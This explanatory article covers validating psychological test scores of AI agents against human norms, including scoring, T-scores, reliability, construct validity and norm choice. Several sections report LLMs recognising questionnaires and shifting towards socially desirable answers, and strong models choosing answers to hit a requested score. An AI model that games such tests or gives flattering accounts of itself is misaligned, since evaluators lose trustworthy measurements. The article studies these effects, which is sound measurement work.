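# Validating psychological test profiles of AI agents against human norms

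## Test scores, human norms and agent parameters

Psychological tests assign scores to human attributes that can't be observed directly, such as extraversion or loss aversion. Researchers now give the same tests to AI agents, mostly to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that produce text one word or word fragment at a time. A developer can give an agent a personality or a set of motives, for instance by telling it to answer as an outgoing person, and then use a human test to check whether the scores come out as intended. Validation means finding out what conclusions those scores support. It draws on psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, and much of its vocabulary predates LLMs.

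*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the field, traces the idea of giving machines psychological tests to a 1964 program by Evans that solved parts of intelligence tests. By the early 2000s some researchers spoke of "psychometric AI", meaning systems that would do well on every established test of mental ability. Most items on an intelligence test have right answers, but items on a personality questionnaire don't, so a personality score means little until someone compares it with other respondents' scores or with what the respondent does elsewhere.

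### From answers to a scale score

A questionnaire consists of items, usually short statements that the respondent rates as descriptions of itself. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of such items that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg presented in 1996. In its 50-item sample questionnaire, which is typical, the respondent rates statements such as "Am the life of the party" from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). These answers are self-reports, which means that the respondent describes itself and no one observes its behavior.

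Ten of the 50 items form the extraversion scale. Agreement counts towards the trait on the five forward-keyed items ("Start conversations") and against it on the five reverse-keyed items ("Don't talk a lot"). Under the IPIP scoring rule, a forward-keyed item scores the number the respondent marked, and a reverse-keyed item scores six minus that number, so a 5 becomes a 1. The scale score is the sum over the items, which many researchers then divide by the number of items to return to the 1-to-5 range. If a respondent's forward-keyed answers add up to 20 and its reverse-keyed answers add up to 19 after reversal, the sum is 39 and the score per item is 3.9.

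The whole questionnaire covers the Big Five, the five broad traits that personality psychologists use most: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists identified them with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items whose answers correlate across many people. Each trait is a continuum, and IPIP warns users against sorting people into types such as "introvert" and "extravert". A respondent's five scores make up its test profile.

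| Big Five trait | Name of the IPIP scale | Forward / reverse items | Example item | Score if every answer is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Extraversion | 5 / 5 | "Am the life of the party" | 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | Agreeableness | 6 / 4 | "Sympathize with others' feelings" | 3.2 |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness | 6 / 4 | "Am always prepared" | 3.2 |
| Neuroticism | Emotional Stability (neuroticism turned round) | 2 / 8 | "Get stressed out easily" (reverse-keyed) | 2.4 |
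| Openness | Intellect/Imagination | 7 / 3 | "Have a vivid imagination" | 3.4 |

The last column is calculated from the scoring key. A respondent that marks "moderately accurate" fifty times without reading the items gets a profile that looks like a slightly nervous person with some imagination. The forward and reverse items cancel out this habit on the extraversion scale, but not on Emotional Stability, where eight of the ten items are reverse-keyed. A tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says is a response bias. In LLMs, it is a serious enough alternative to the trait as an explanation for scores that researchers model it formally.

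In the IPIP advice, the keying has the more modest purpose of keeping people reading, since a block of similar items invites the same answer to all of them. According to the same advice, the order of the items and the number of response options make little difference to results, but that claim rests on experience with people. Ye and colleagues warn that the answers of LLMs depend on the prompt, the context and the way the software picks each word, which makes it harder to assume that there is a stable trait to measure.

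### Human norms

A score of 3.9 lies above the midpoint of the scale, but so may the scores of most people. Human norms supply the missing comparison. They are the distribution of scores in a human reference sample, and the usual way to place a score within them takes two steps:

z = (score − mean) / SD

T = 50 + 10z

The mean and the standard deviation (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread) come from the reference sample, so a T-score of 50 is average for that sample and every 10 points is one SD. In an invented sample with a mean of 3.4 and an SD of 0.6, the score of 3.9 gives z = 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 and T = 58. If the sample's scores follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, about 80 percent of its members score lower, so the respondent is at about the 80th percentile. If the curve is lopsided, counting how many people in the sample actually scored lower is safer.

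An IPIP rule of thumb treats scores within half a standard deviation of the mean as average, so a T of 58 counts as high. But against another invented sample, with a mean of 3.7 and an SD of 0.5, the same score of 3.9 gives a T of 54, which counts as average. IPIP therefore recommends that researchers compute the mean and SD from their own sample. A sample of AI agents would yield agent norms, so researchers who want to compare agents with humans can instead use published human norms. *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland* (Twomey and Johnson, 2022) provides free tables by age group, based on 18,591 people who took a 300-item IPIP questionnaire.

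Borrowed norms can mislead badly even when the respondents are human. Uttl et al. (2025), in *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)*, gave a 344-item clinical questionnaire to Canadian university students and scored the 204 usable answer sheets against American norms from 1990. About 95 percent of the students had an "elevated" T-score, meaning 60 or more, on at least one of 22 scales. Much of this could be chance. About 16 percent of the norm group would reach 60 on a single normally distributed scale, and about 98 percent would reach it on at least one of 22 unrelated scales. Real scales overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still large. The students' average scores are stronger evidence of a mismatch, with a mean T-score of 67 for anxiety and 64 for depression, where a group that matched the norms would average 50. Either the students were far more troubled than American adults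 in 1990 or they used the items differently, and T-scores alone are not enough to tell which. An agent tested on many scales will also look unusual on some of them by chance, and its T-scores are only as meaningful as the comparison with the norm group.

### Reliability

Reliability is how far scores agree across items, wordings and repetitions. Researchers most often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures agreement across items. The primer *We Can Do Better* explains it with a scale of six items. There are ten ways to split the six items into two halves of three, and each split gives an estimate of how closely respondents' scores on one half follow their scores on the other. Alpha is the average of those ten estimates. A value near 1 means that the items rank respondents in much the same order. Alpha therefore requires respondents who differ from each other, so it can't be calculated for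 a single agent that takes a test once.

Reliability determines the precision of a score. The standard error of a T-score is 10 × √(1 − reliability), so with an alpha of 0.84, the invented T of 58 has a standard error of 4 points. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 50 to about 66, or from the middle of the human sample to roughly its top 5 percent. A claim that an agent "matches the 80th percentile" based on one ten-item scale is subject to this uncertainty.

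High reliability does not show that a test measures a single attribute, let alone the intended one. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* explains that agreement among items is necessary but not sufficient for a scale to measure a single attribute, and that a test mixing several attributes can still have a high alpha. An LLM agent set to always pick the most likely next word (greedy decoding) will give identical answers every time it takes the same questionnaire, but this agreement comes from the software setting and is not evidence of a stable trait.

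### Construct validity

Validity concerns what a test score measures. The standard account of validity for attributes that nobody can observe is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which followed an attempt by a committee of the American Psychological Association to say what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. An employer who wants to predict job performance can correlate test scores with job performance, but for an attribute like anxiety there is no outside measure that everybody accepts as definitive. Cronbach and Meehl called such an attribute a construct, "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity concerns the case for reading the score as a measure of that attribute.

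In Cronbach and Meehl's worked example, test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using X to predict sweating, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students might also sweat over exams. The psychologist therefore collects more data. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shock, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class, vocational aim or value orientation, although a measure of ambition should. They conclude that one can be fairly confident that X measures proneness to anxiety, provided that the current theory of anxiety predicts this whole pattern, including the near-absent correlations.

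Psychologists now sort the evidence roughly as follows:

- Content evidence: the items cover the whole construct and nothing else.
- Convergent evidence: scores agree with other measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant evidence: scores do not follow measures of different constructs.
- Criterion evidence: scores predict a relevant outcome outside the test.

According to the 2014 edition of the American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, and the phrase "the validity of the test" is an error. Decades of evidence that a questionnaire measures extraversion in adults therefore support an interpretation of adults' scores, but not of an LLM's scores on the same questionnaire. The 1955 definition also refers to attributes "of people". Theorists still dispute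 what validity requires beyond a favourable pattern of evidence, but on either side of that dispute, validity for agents has to be established separately.

### Where an agent's parameters sit

With a human respondent, the psychologist has to infer the attribute from the answers. With an agent, somebody has often set it. The settings that should produce a certain test profile are the agent's parameter profile, and they can sit in several places. For an LLM the formula in Ye and colleagues helps to locate them:

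P(next token | text so far) = f(text so far; θ)

A token is a word or word fragment, f is the network, and θ stands for its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A prompt such as "You are very outgoing" is part of the text so far. It is the easiest setting to change, and changing it leaves the network as it was. Further training on the writing of outgoing people either changes θ or fits a small added vector while the original weights stay fixed. A researcher can also change the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. Pushing these in a chosen direction during use is called steering, and it leaves the prompt and weights unchanged.

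Other agents have motives written into their programs as explicit parameters. A simulated character may have a number for the strength of its need for achievement, and an economic agent may have a loss-aversion coefficient of 2, so that a loss weighs twice as much as an equal gain. The decision rule uses the number at every choice, so the parameter's role in the program is known. But the parameter may not correspond to the human attribute of the same name, since a programmer can call a variable "affiliation" without making it behave like the human need for company.

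None of these settings is measured in T-scores. The setting "very outgoing" might produce a T-score of 58 in one model and 75 in another, and doubling the steering strength does not necessarily double the shift. Calibration means adjusting the parameter profile until the agent's answers match a target test profile or a set of human data.

### Three claims from one matching profile

Suppose a developer wanted an agent to have a T-score of 58 for extraversion, and after calibration it scores 58. People use such a match to support three claims, each stronger than the last. The control claim is that the setting worked, the description claim is that the score describes the agent, and the motive claim is that the score reveals what drives the agent. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that more ambitious claims need more support but also tend to be more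 useful, which helps to explain why people are tempted to make them early.

To show that a setting controls the scores, it is enough to vary the setting and measure them, preferably comparing the results with those of the same agent without the setting and checking whether the other four traits changed. This resembles the bare correlation between test X and sweating palms, which relates two observable things without a construct. This evidence can also be nearly circular. A prompt to be outgoing and an item about starting conversations mean almost the same thing, so their agreement may show little more than that the model follows instructions.

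The description claim needs evidence from outside the questionnaire. If a high score describes an agent accurately, the agent should give similar answers when the wording changes and start more conversations than a low scorer when it works with other agents. Ye and colleagues deliberately stop at description. They define a construct in an LLM as a systematic pattern in its responses that psychometric methods can measure, and do not claim that it reflects a genuine psychological state.

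To support the motive claim, a researcher has to rule out other causes of the same pattern. An agent may talk a lot because its prompt told it to, or because it is continuing to play a talkative character from its training text, and either agent could pass every check on the description claim. A researcher can tell these explanations apart only when circumstances change, for instance when the prompt is removed or when talking starts to interfere with another goal the agent was given. If an agent has explicit motive variables, the programmer already knows what drives its choices and has to find out whether a test written for people detects it.

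## Choosing the claim, the test and the human comparison group

Researchers validating an agent's test profile have to make several decisions before testing, starting with what the scores should prove. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, sorts studies by the role the LLM plays: a research tool, an evaluation target whose behavior the researcher describes, a simulator of human answers, or a model of human thinking. The required evidence increases roughly in that order.

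A T-score compares an agent with people, even when a developer is evaluating only that agent. Lin requires measurement invariance (the property that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two groups) before anyone interprets a direct comparison between human and LLM scores, but not when a researcher describes a single model on its own. The requirement therefore applies to T-scores. A developer who only wants to know whether a prompt makes an agent more outgoing can use raw scores without the norms.

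### A claim that could fail

The claim also needs a result that would refute it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, criticise a common design in which researchers give an LLM a Big Five questionnaire, find no significant difference between its average scores and human averages, and conclude that its personality resembles a human one. In one reference sample, the human averages run from 2.89 to 3.66 on a 1-to-5 scale, depending on the trait, so scores near the midpoint can easily match them. On a different questionnaire, the IPIP, a respondent who marks "moderately accurate" for all fifty items would also look human, with scores between 3.0 and 3.6 once Emotional Stability is reversed to give neuroticism.

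Even if the LLM's averages had been far from the human ones, the researchers could still have concluded that it had a personality, just an unusual one. Sühr and colleagues therefore adopt the psychologist Paul Meehl's requirement that a test put a theory in "grave danger" of being refuted.

For the invented agent with a target T-score of 58 for extraversion, a riskier claim would be that the score stays between 53 and 63 across ten rewordings of the questionnaire, that the same agent without its prompt scores outside that range, and that no other trait score changes by more than 5 points. An agent that gives the same default answers with or without the prompt would fail. The limits are a matter of judgement, but the developer has to set them before seeing any scores.

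### Items about parties and worries

Personality questionnaires include many statements like "I like to go to parties". An LLM will rate such a statement if asked, but it has no experience of parties to report.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, discusses the item "I worry about the future" and applies a strict condition on validity from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues. The respondent must have the attribute being measured, and changes in the attribute must cause changes in the score. Human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current language models have these. It's therefore unclear what an LLM's score refers to when it agrees with the item.

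This objection is weaker when the agent plays a character. An office worker in a social simulation can go to parties, so the item is a fair question about the character, whether or not it is a fair question about the underlying model.

For an agent without a character, the developer can keep the odd items, drop them or rewrite them. Lin recommends rewriting them by keeping the theoretical core of the construct, removing wording that fits only humans, and tying each item to something observable in the output. For example, "Start conversations" might become "Bring up topics that the user has not mentioned". But the human norms apply to the original wording, so the developer can't look up the new total in the published table.

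Dropping items is less of a problem if the human answers to each item are public. The psychologist John Johnson has published such archives for the IPIP-NEO, a family of longer IPIP questionnaires. A developer who removes two items from a ten-item scale can use the archive to compute the human mean and SD for the other eight.

### Items the model has already seen

Popular questionnaires and their scoring keys are widely available online, so a model's training data may include them, a problem called contamination. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured contamination in 21 models for four questionnaires: the Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and the Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Each model did five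 tasks, and the results are averages over the questionnaires and three runs.

| Task for the model | Measure | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the item, given the test's name and the item number | Similarity in meaning | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 (a short definition of the trait) |
| Fill in the item's missing keyword | Share correct | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.16 to 0.41 (10th percentile of the models, by test) |
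| Name the dimension the item measures | F1 (1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 (guessing, BFI-44) |
| Give the official score of each answer option | Average error in points | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 (guessing, 5-point scale) |
| Choose an answer that earns a requested score | Average error in points | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 (guessing, 5-point scale) |

The evidence that models memorised the items' wording is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On average, the models' attempts to write out an item were no closer to the original than a general definition of the trait. GPT-5 did clearly better, while Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.10. The near-perfect result for naming an item's dimension is also poor evidence of contamination, since anyone who understands "is talkative" can link it to extraversion without having seen the test.

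The two scoring tasks are more worrying for validation. GPT-5 assigned almost exactly the right number of points to each answer, including on reverse-keyed items, and could use the scoring rules to hit a requested score. Llama 3.1 405B did worse than guessing at scoring the options, but larger models in a family generally did better than smaller ones, so there is little reason to expect the problem to fade. If a developer prompts a strong model to be outgoing and then gives it the BFI-44, a high score might mean that the prompt changed the model's conduct in general, or only that the model picked the answers an outgoing respondent would give.

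It is unknown how often models aim for a particular score without being told to. Han and colleagues gave the models a target score, and didn't test whether models do this unprompted or whether contamination shifts their ordinary scores.

Developers of AI tests have long known about the general problem. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes how developers could study the tasks in a human intelligence test, solve the abstract problem themselves and write the solution into the program, as Evans did in the 1960s. Reusing test material is still common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and found that 38.2 percent took material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Bean, Kearns and colleagues prefer newly written items, and they want benchmarks that adapt old material to report results on both the original and adapted versions.

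For personality tests, this advice conflicts with the need for norms, because a new item has none until people have answered it. The most convincing design, and the most expensive, is to give both the published test and the new items to a human sample and then to the agent. If the two sets of items agree in people but not in the agent, familiarity with the published test is a serious possible explanation, although the new wording might also affect a model differently than it affects people.

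### Choosing the norm sample

Johnson's archives hold answers from several hundred thousand people who took an IPIP-NEO questionnaire online. These people were volunteers curious about their own personality, and they do not represent the population of any country. National norms, such as Twomey and Johnson's tables for the United Kingdom and Ireland, narrow the comparison to people of similar age from one place. Clinical norms compare a respondent with patients, or with a general sample in which most people are well.

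The choice of norm sample can change the result more than many calibration steps do. The extraversion score of 3.9 is at about the 80th percentile of the first invented sample but only the 66th percentile of the second (mean 3.7, SD 0.5). The agent would need a score of about 4.1 to reach the 80th percentile of the second sample, so a developer who switches norms after calibration has to calibrate again. The written claim should name the norm sample, because a developer who tries enough norm tables after the test can find a match for almost any score.

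If a prompt describes a 25-year-old Irish nurse, the obvious comparison group is young adults in Ireland, or nurses if enough of them have been tested. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares the questionnaire answers of simulated psychiatric patients, a type of system used to train clinicians, with de-identified public data from real people. For training, the spread of scores matters as much as the mean, because trainees need to see mild and severe cases as well as typical ones.

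An assistant without a persona has no natural norm group. Sühr and colleagues call this a population mismatch, and choosing a different country's norms doesn't fix it. Test makers use human answers to estimate how strongly each item reflects its trait, and those estimates may not hold for a respondent that isn't human. A developer can still report where the agent's score would rank among, for example, adults in the country where most of its users live, since those users will compare the agent with people they know. That percentile ranks only the agent's test score, and the developer needs further evidence before treating it as the agent's level of extraversion.

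### What counts as one respondent

A human norm sample contains one set of answers per person. With LLMs, the "person" could be a model, a prompted persona, or a single run of either. Sühr and colleagues find no consensus among researchers on which to use, and object to choosing ad hoc. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026), for instance, gives scales for depression, anxiety, stress and life satisfaction to a large population of persona-prompted instances from several model families, but warns against treating LLMs as human participants.

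The way a developer collects scores determines what their spread means. If the same agent takes a questionnaire a hundred times, the results resemble one person retaking a test, so their spread indicates reliability. The SD in a norm table measures how much people differ from each other, so comparing the two can't show that LLMs are less varied than humans. Scores from a hundred different personas are more comparable to scores from a hundred people, but they all come from one set of weights.

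The choice also determines how much evidence there is. Suppose a researcher tests ten models a hundred times each and wants to draw a conclusion about models in general. The usual correction for clustered data is:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Here N is the number of answer sheets, m is the number of runs per model, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) is the share of the variance that comes from differences between models. With N = 1,000, m = 100 and an ICC of 0.9, the effective sample size is about 11. Running each of the 10 models 100 times instead of once therefore adds about as much information as including one more model. Lin lists treating such runs as independent observations, called pseudoreplication, among the common failures and wants researchers to define the unit of analysis in advance.

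Even counting models is difficult. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500, but Sühr and colleagues point out that many derive from a few pre-trained models, so the entries may not be independent of one another.

To validate one particular agent, it makes sense to test it as people will use it, with the same model version, prompt and settings. Repeated runs of that configuration show how precise its scores are, but they provide no evidence about the next version.

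### Clinical cut-offs on chatbots

Clinical questionnaires often come with a cut-off, a score above which a person may have a disorder and should see a clinician. The GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety scale with scores from 0 to 21, has cut-offs of 5 for mild, 10 for moderate and 15 for severe anxiety. These cut-offs are meaningful because researchers can compare people's scores with clinicians' diagnoses, but no such diagnoses exist for chatbots.

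In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) nevertheless applied human cut-offs to ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. They cast each model as a psychotherapy client, assured it that it could fully trust its therapist, and asked about its early years, fears and relationships. Then, with the model still in the client role, they gave it about twenty self-report scales. In the first version of the paper, they reported that all three models met or exceeded thresholds for overlapping syndromes. They called this "synthetic psychopathology" and argued that it went beyond role-play, but they made no claim about subjective experience and described the cut-offs as a metaphor for interpretation. The NDTV news story *AI Chatbots 'Recall' Trauma And Fear In Therapy-Style Study* reported a warning from unnamed experts that such conversations could get around safeguards and make users think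 that the AI has a human-like mind.

Khadangi and colleagues used strange comparison groups, since one of their depression scales was written for women around childbirth and another for elderly people. They also changed "over the past week" to "over your recent interactions with users" but kept the thresholds set for the original wording.

The format also had large effects. ChatGPT in its standard mode scored 7 on the GAD-7 when the items came one at a time and 0 when the whole questionnaire came in one prompt, while Gemini 3.0 Fast rose from 7 to 16 with the same change. When ChatGPT and Grok saw a whole questionnaire, they often named it and no longer reported most of the symptoms. Han and colleagues measured this kind of test knowledge. A fourth model, Claude, declined the client role.

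An experiment in a later version of the paper provides the strongest evidence against the clinical reading. The researchers kept the questions the same and changed only the interviewer's manner, running 25 sessions in each of four styles. The average GAD-7 score was 13.1 with a warm therapist and 14.0 with one who reframed the model's answers as in cognitive therapy. It was 0.04 with a neutral interviewer and 0.00 with one who declined to engage emotionally. By the human score ranges, 80 percent of the warm sessions and 96 percent of the cognitive-therapy sessions showed moderate or severe anxiety, while none of the neutral sessions showed even mild anxiety. The models identified the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, so recognition can't explain the difference. In this version, the researchers use the human ranges only to describe the scores, not to diagnose.

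They still maintain that the therapy answers reveal something stable. In another experiment they counted recurring themes such as training, punishment, evaluation and shame. Starting a fresh conversation for every question hardly changed the total, and the first answers contained 2.33 themes on average with or without the history. The themes also appeared in a performance review with no therapist, although a performance review invites talk about evaluation and limits. This is fair evidence that the models habitually describe themselves in terms of training and constraint, but it doesn't validate the GAD-7, because the anxiety scores don't track these themes. The technical themes were more frequent in the neutral sessions than in the warm ones (2.54 against 1.99 per answer), yet the anxiety score in the neutral sessions was practically zero.

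*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues more generally that researchers may infer a model's tendencies from controlled probes, since clinicians also infer disorders from behavior, interviews and questionnaires without looking inside the brain. That seems right as an argument for testing behavior, but it doesn't justify applying human thresholds to models, because in people other evidence connects the score with an illness. The study trained its models on synthetic text generated from the criteria in DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, and leaves the comparison with real patients to future work.

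### Human tests or tests made for AI

Sühr and colleagues conclude from problems like these that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. In their view, researchers should find out how LLMs differ from each other, write test items for those dimensions, and check the resulting scores against behavior. The new tests might omit traits such as anxiety and include others that have no human counterpart. Researchers would also have an advantage over psychologists, because they can retest the same respondent with the answer options in a different order, or control what it learned beforehand.

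*Machine Psychometrics*, by Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin of the company Evolutionairy AI (2026), proposes a test profile that includes how well an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy, how easily a user can talk it into a false claim, and how reliably it distinguishes what it knows from what it infers. Someone choosing an assistant for a hospital would learn more from these scores than from its extraversion score.

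However, AI-specific tests still have many of the old problems. Sühr and colleagues themselves say it is unresolved what the population of LLMs is, how to draw a representative sample from it, and how to keep a test valid while the models change so quickly. A published AI test can end up in training data just as a human one can, which is partly why Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin want a program to generate new scenarios. Without human respondents, a new test can't show whether an agent is more gullible than a person.

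The case for keeping human tests is mostly practical. Ye and colleagues argue that agents increasingly work in roles where they deal with people, so measuring and controlling how human-like traits appear in their output is useful regardless of the internal mechanism. Developers also specify agents in human terms. Someone who asks for a warm and orderly tutor is describing agreeableness and conscientiousness. Lin suggests a compromise, "computational analogs", which keep a construct's role in psychological theory but redefine the construct for a system that works differently from a brain.

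The position paper's title is more absolute than its argument. Sühr and colleagues object to reading an LLM's score as a measure of the human trait without validating the test again for LLMs. Their objection doesn't rule out using a human test after that validation, or using it to support a weaker claim. An agent that stands in for a patient or a survey respondent has to take the human test, because the claim is that it answers as people do. Anyone who prefers a human questionnaire for measuring an assistant's own dispositions has to show that its scores predict what the assistant does.

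## Giving the test and separating trait from response bias

People usually answer a questionnaire in one sitting and remember some of their earlier answers, and human norms reflect those conditions. With an LLM, the tester decides how many items to put in a prompt, whether to show the model its earlier answers, how to convert its replies to numbers, and what to do when it refuses to answer. Some of these decisions can change a score by more than 8 T-score points, which is the difference between the invented agent (T = 58) and the average person.

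### One item at a time or the whole questionnaire

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight LLMs a 100-item IPIP questionnaire in batches, starting a new conversation for each batch. When GPT-4 received twenty items per prompt instead of one, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. All five traits moved towards the end that people prefer, by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations (12 T-score points). Psychologists call this social desirability bias, a tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

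Salecha and colleagues think the models' answers shift because the models recognize that they are taking a personality test. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey over 90 percent of the time. When the prompt stated that this was a Big Five survey, GPT-4's answers to single items shifted about as much as they did with five items per prompt. Rewording or shuffling the items made little difference, but reverse-keying every item cut the shift roughly in half, to 0.54 standard deviations. Newer models tended to shift more. When the number of items per prompt rose from one to ten, Llama 2 shifted by 0.18 standard deviations and Llama 3 by 0.98.

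GPT-4's single-item scores all lay between 2.87 and 3.64, near the midpoint of 3. It may have given noncommittal answers to statements presented without context, so the single-item answers aren't necessarily the honest ones.

In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) ran a similar comparison on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1. Each model answered four health questionnaires as "a random member of the public". In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were healthier when the model received all the items at once than when it received them separately. On the GAD-7 anxiety scale, GPT-4o mini averaged 7.7 with the whole questionnaire and 15.8 with separate items, which is above the cut-off for severe anxiety. The German norm sample averaged about 3, so neither procedure came close to the human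 average.

The direction of the shift also varies. GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw the whole alcohol questionnaire, and in the therapy-style experiment described earlier, Gemini's anxiety score rose with the full questionnaire. A developer therefore can't correct for the shift by subtracting a fixed amount. O'Malley also warns that the design can't show that recognizing the test caused the shift, because a longer prompt might also give the conversation a more clinical tone or pull answers towards the middle of the scale.

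Flattering profiles persist in newer models. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* lists GPT-5's BFI scores beside those of a human sample. Converted to T-scores, GPT-5's results are about 66 for conscientiousness, 61 for openness, 58 for agreeableness and 39 for neuroticism, but only 49 for extraversion. This profile is weak evidence of bias by itself, because developers train assistants to be careful and calm, so an accurate description of GPT-5 might look much the same.

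Presenting the whole questionnaire, as people see it, is the natural default for a comparison with human norms. Also presenting each item separately takes little extra work, and the difference between the two scores shows how much the result depends on the procedure.

### Order, wording and memory

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, collected over two million answers from 25 open-source models on the BFI-44, the Short Dark Triad and versions of both rewritten for LLMs. In most experiments they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to 0, so answers could change only if the input changed. They asked the questions one by one in a running conversation and shuffled the order 250 times. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers varied with an SD above 0.3 on the five-point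 scale. Order matters because a model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues.

A scale score would vary less than that figure suggests, because their measure is the SD of the answers to a single question. If the errors on ten items were independent, an SD of 0.3 per item would shrink to about 0.1 for their average, or one to two T-score points in a typical human sample. Errors that all follow from the same early answer would cancel less. Tosato and colleagues contrast the models with people, who describe themselves fairly consistently, but they did not retest any people.

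Their other results rule out some easy fixes:

- Rewriting items for LLMs did not help. "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", and the answers varied about as much as before, so odd human content can't be the whole explanation.
- Letting models reason before answering made the answers more variable. The models wrote different justifications in different runs and then reached different ratings.
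- Showing the earlier answers made the four models above 50 billion parameters more consistent and the smaller models much less so.
- Larger models varied less overall, but their scores also moved beyond the typical human range, and answers near the end of a scale have little room to vary.

A Buddhist monk persona lowered variability, while a character with schizophrenia raised it. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) found prompted characters much more repeatable. In five of six models, the scores of patient personas varied by only 2 to 4 percent of their mean across 50 fresh conversations. However, many of these scores were higher than the published scores they should have matched, and in four of five models the scores rose further during a neutral nine-exchange conversation. Repeating the same test is also a weaker check of stability than reordering or rewording it.

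A character's self-reports can also stay stable while observers' ratings of it change. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-ratings of personas with a strong trait rose by only 0.20 points between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation, while observer ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

A tester who varies one factor at a time will miss combinations that matter. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes a study that crossed instructions, item wordings, languages, option labels and option order in 2,500 configurations. Few developers need that many, but even twenty random combinations give a more realistic error margin than twenty repetitions of one prompt.

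### From reply to number

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that temperature and reasoning effort changed the variance of Big Five scores but hardly changed the averages. A tester can therefore use temperature 0 to get a stable average, but has to test the agent at its deployed setting to measure how much its scores will vary in practice.

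A model that answers "4" may have been nearly as likely to answer "5". If the tester can read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, they can record the expected answer instead. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "5" give an expected answer of 4.4. This captures small differences that are lost in whole-number answers, but developers of proprietary models often don't provide access to the probabilities.

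Testers need a rule for handling refusals before testing starts. Tosato and colleagues discarded an entire run if one answer was invalid, which affected at most 0.35 percent of runs. O'Malley generated new answers until each condition had 100 complete trials. Retrying can distort the result. If a model mostly refuses when it would otherwise have reported severe symptoms, the remaining answers will make it look too healthy. Testers can also force the model to output one of the permitted options, which prevents refusals but hides when the model would have refused. Whatever the rule, readers need to know the number of refusals for each item.

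A tester can also do without rating scales and let the model answer open questions, which another LLM then scores. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difficulty with neuroticism, where two wordings of a self-report item and a scored free-text answer give three different estimates. They propose reading the trait from the model's activations instead. They record these under prompts that promote the trait, suppress it or do neither, and calculate:

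score = s₋ + c × (s₊ − s₋)

Here s₊ and s₋ are the scores that an LLM judge gives the text written under the promoting and suppressing prompts, and c measures how far the neutral activations lie along the line from the suppressing activations to the promoting ones. With judge scores of 90 and 10 and a c of 0.6, the result is 58. Ma and colleagues report that these scores are much more stable than questionnaire scores. But stability doesn't show that the judge's scores are correct, and the measure has no human norms because it depends on a model's activations.

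### Ratings or forced choices

On a rating scale, a respondent can agree with every flattering statement. In a forced-choice test, the respondent instead chooses which of two statements about different traits fits better. If both are equally flattering, wanting to look good gives no reason to choose one over the other.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built such a test from 60 IPIP statements. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement was on a nine-point scale, and an optimization program formed 30 pairs whose desirability ratings differed by at most 0.18 points. For each pair, the respondent marks on a seven-point scale which statement is more accurate, and by how much.

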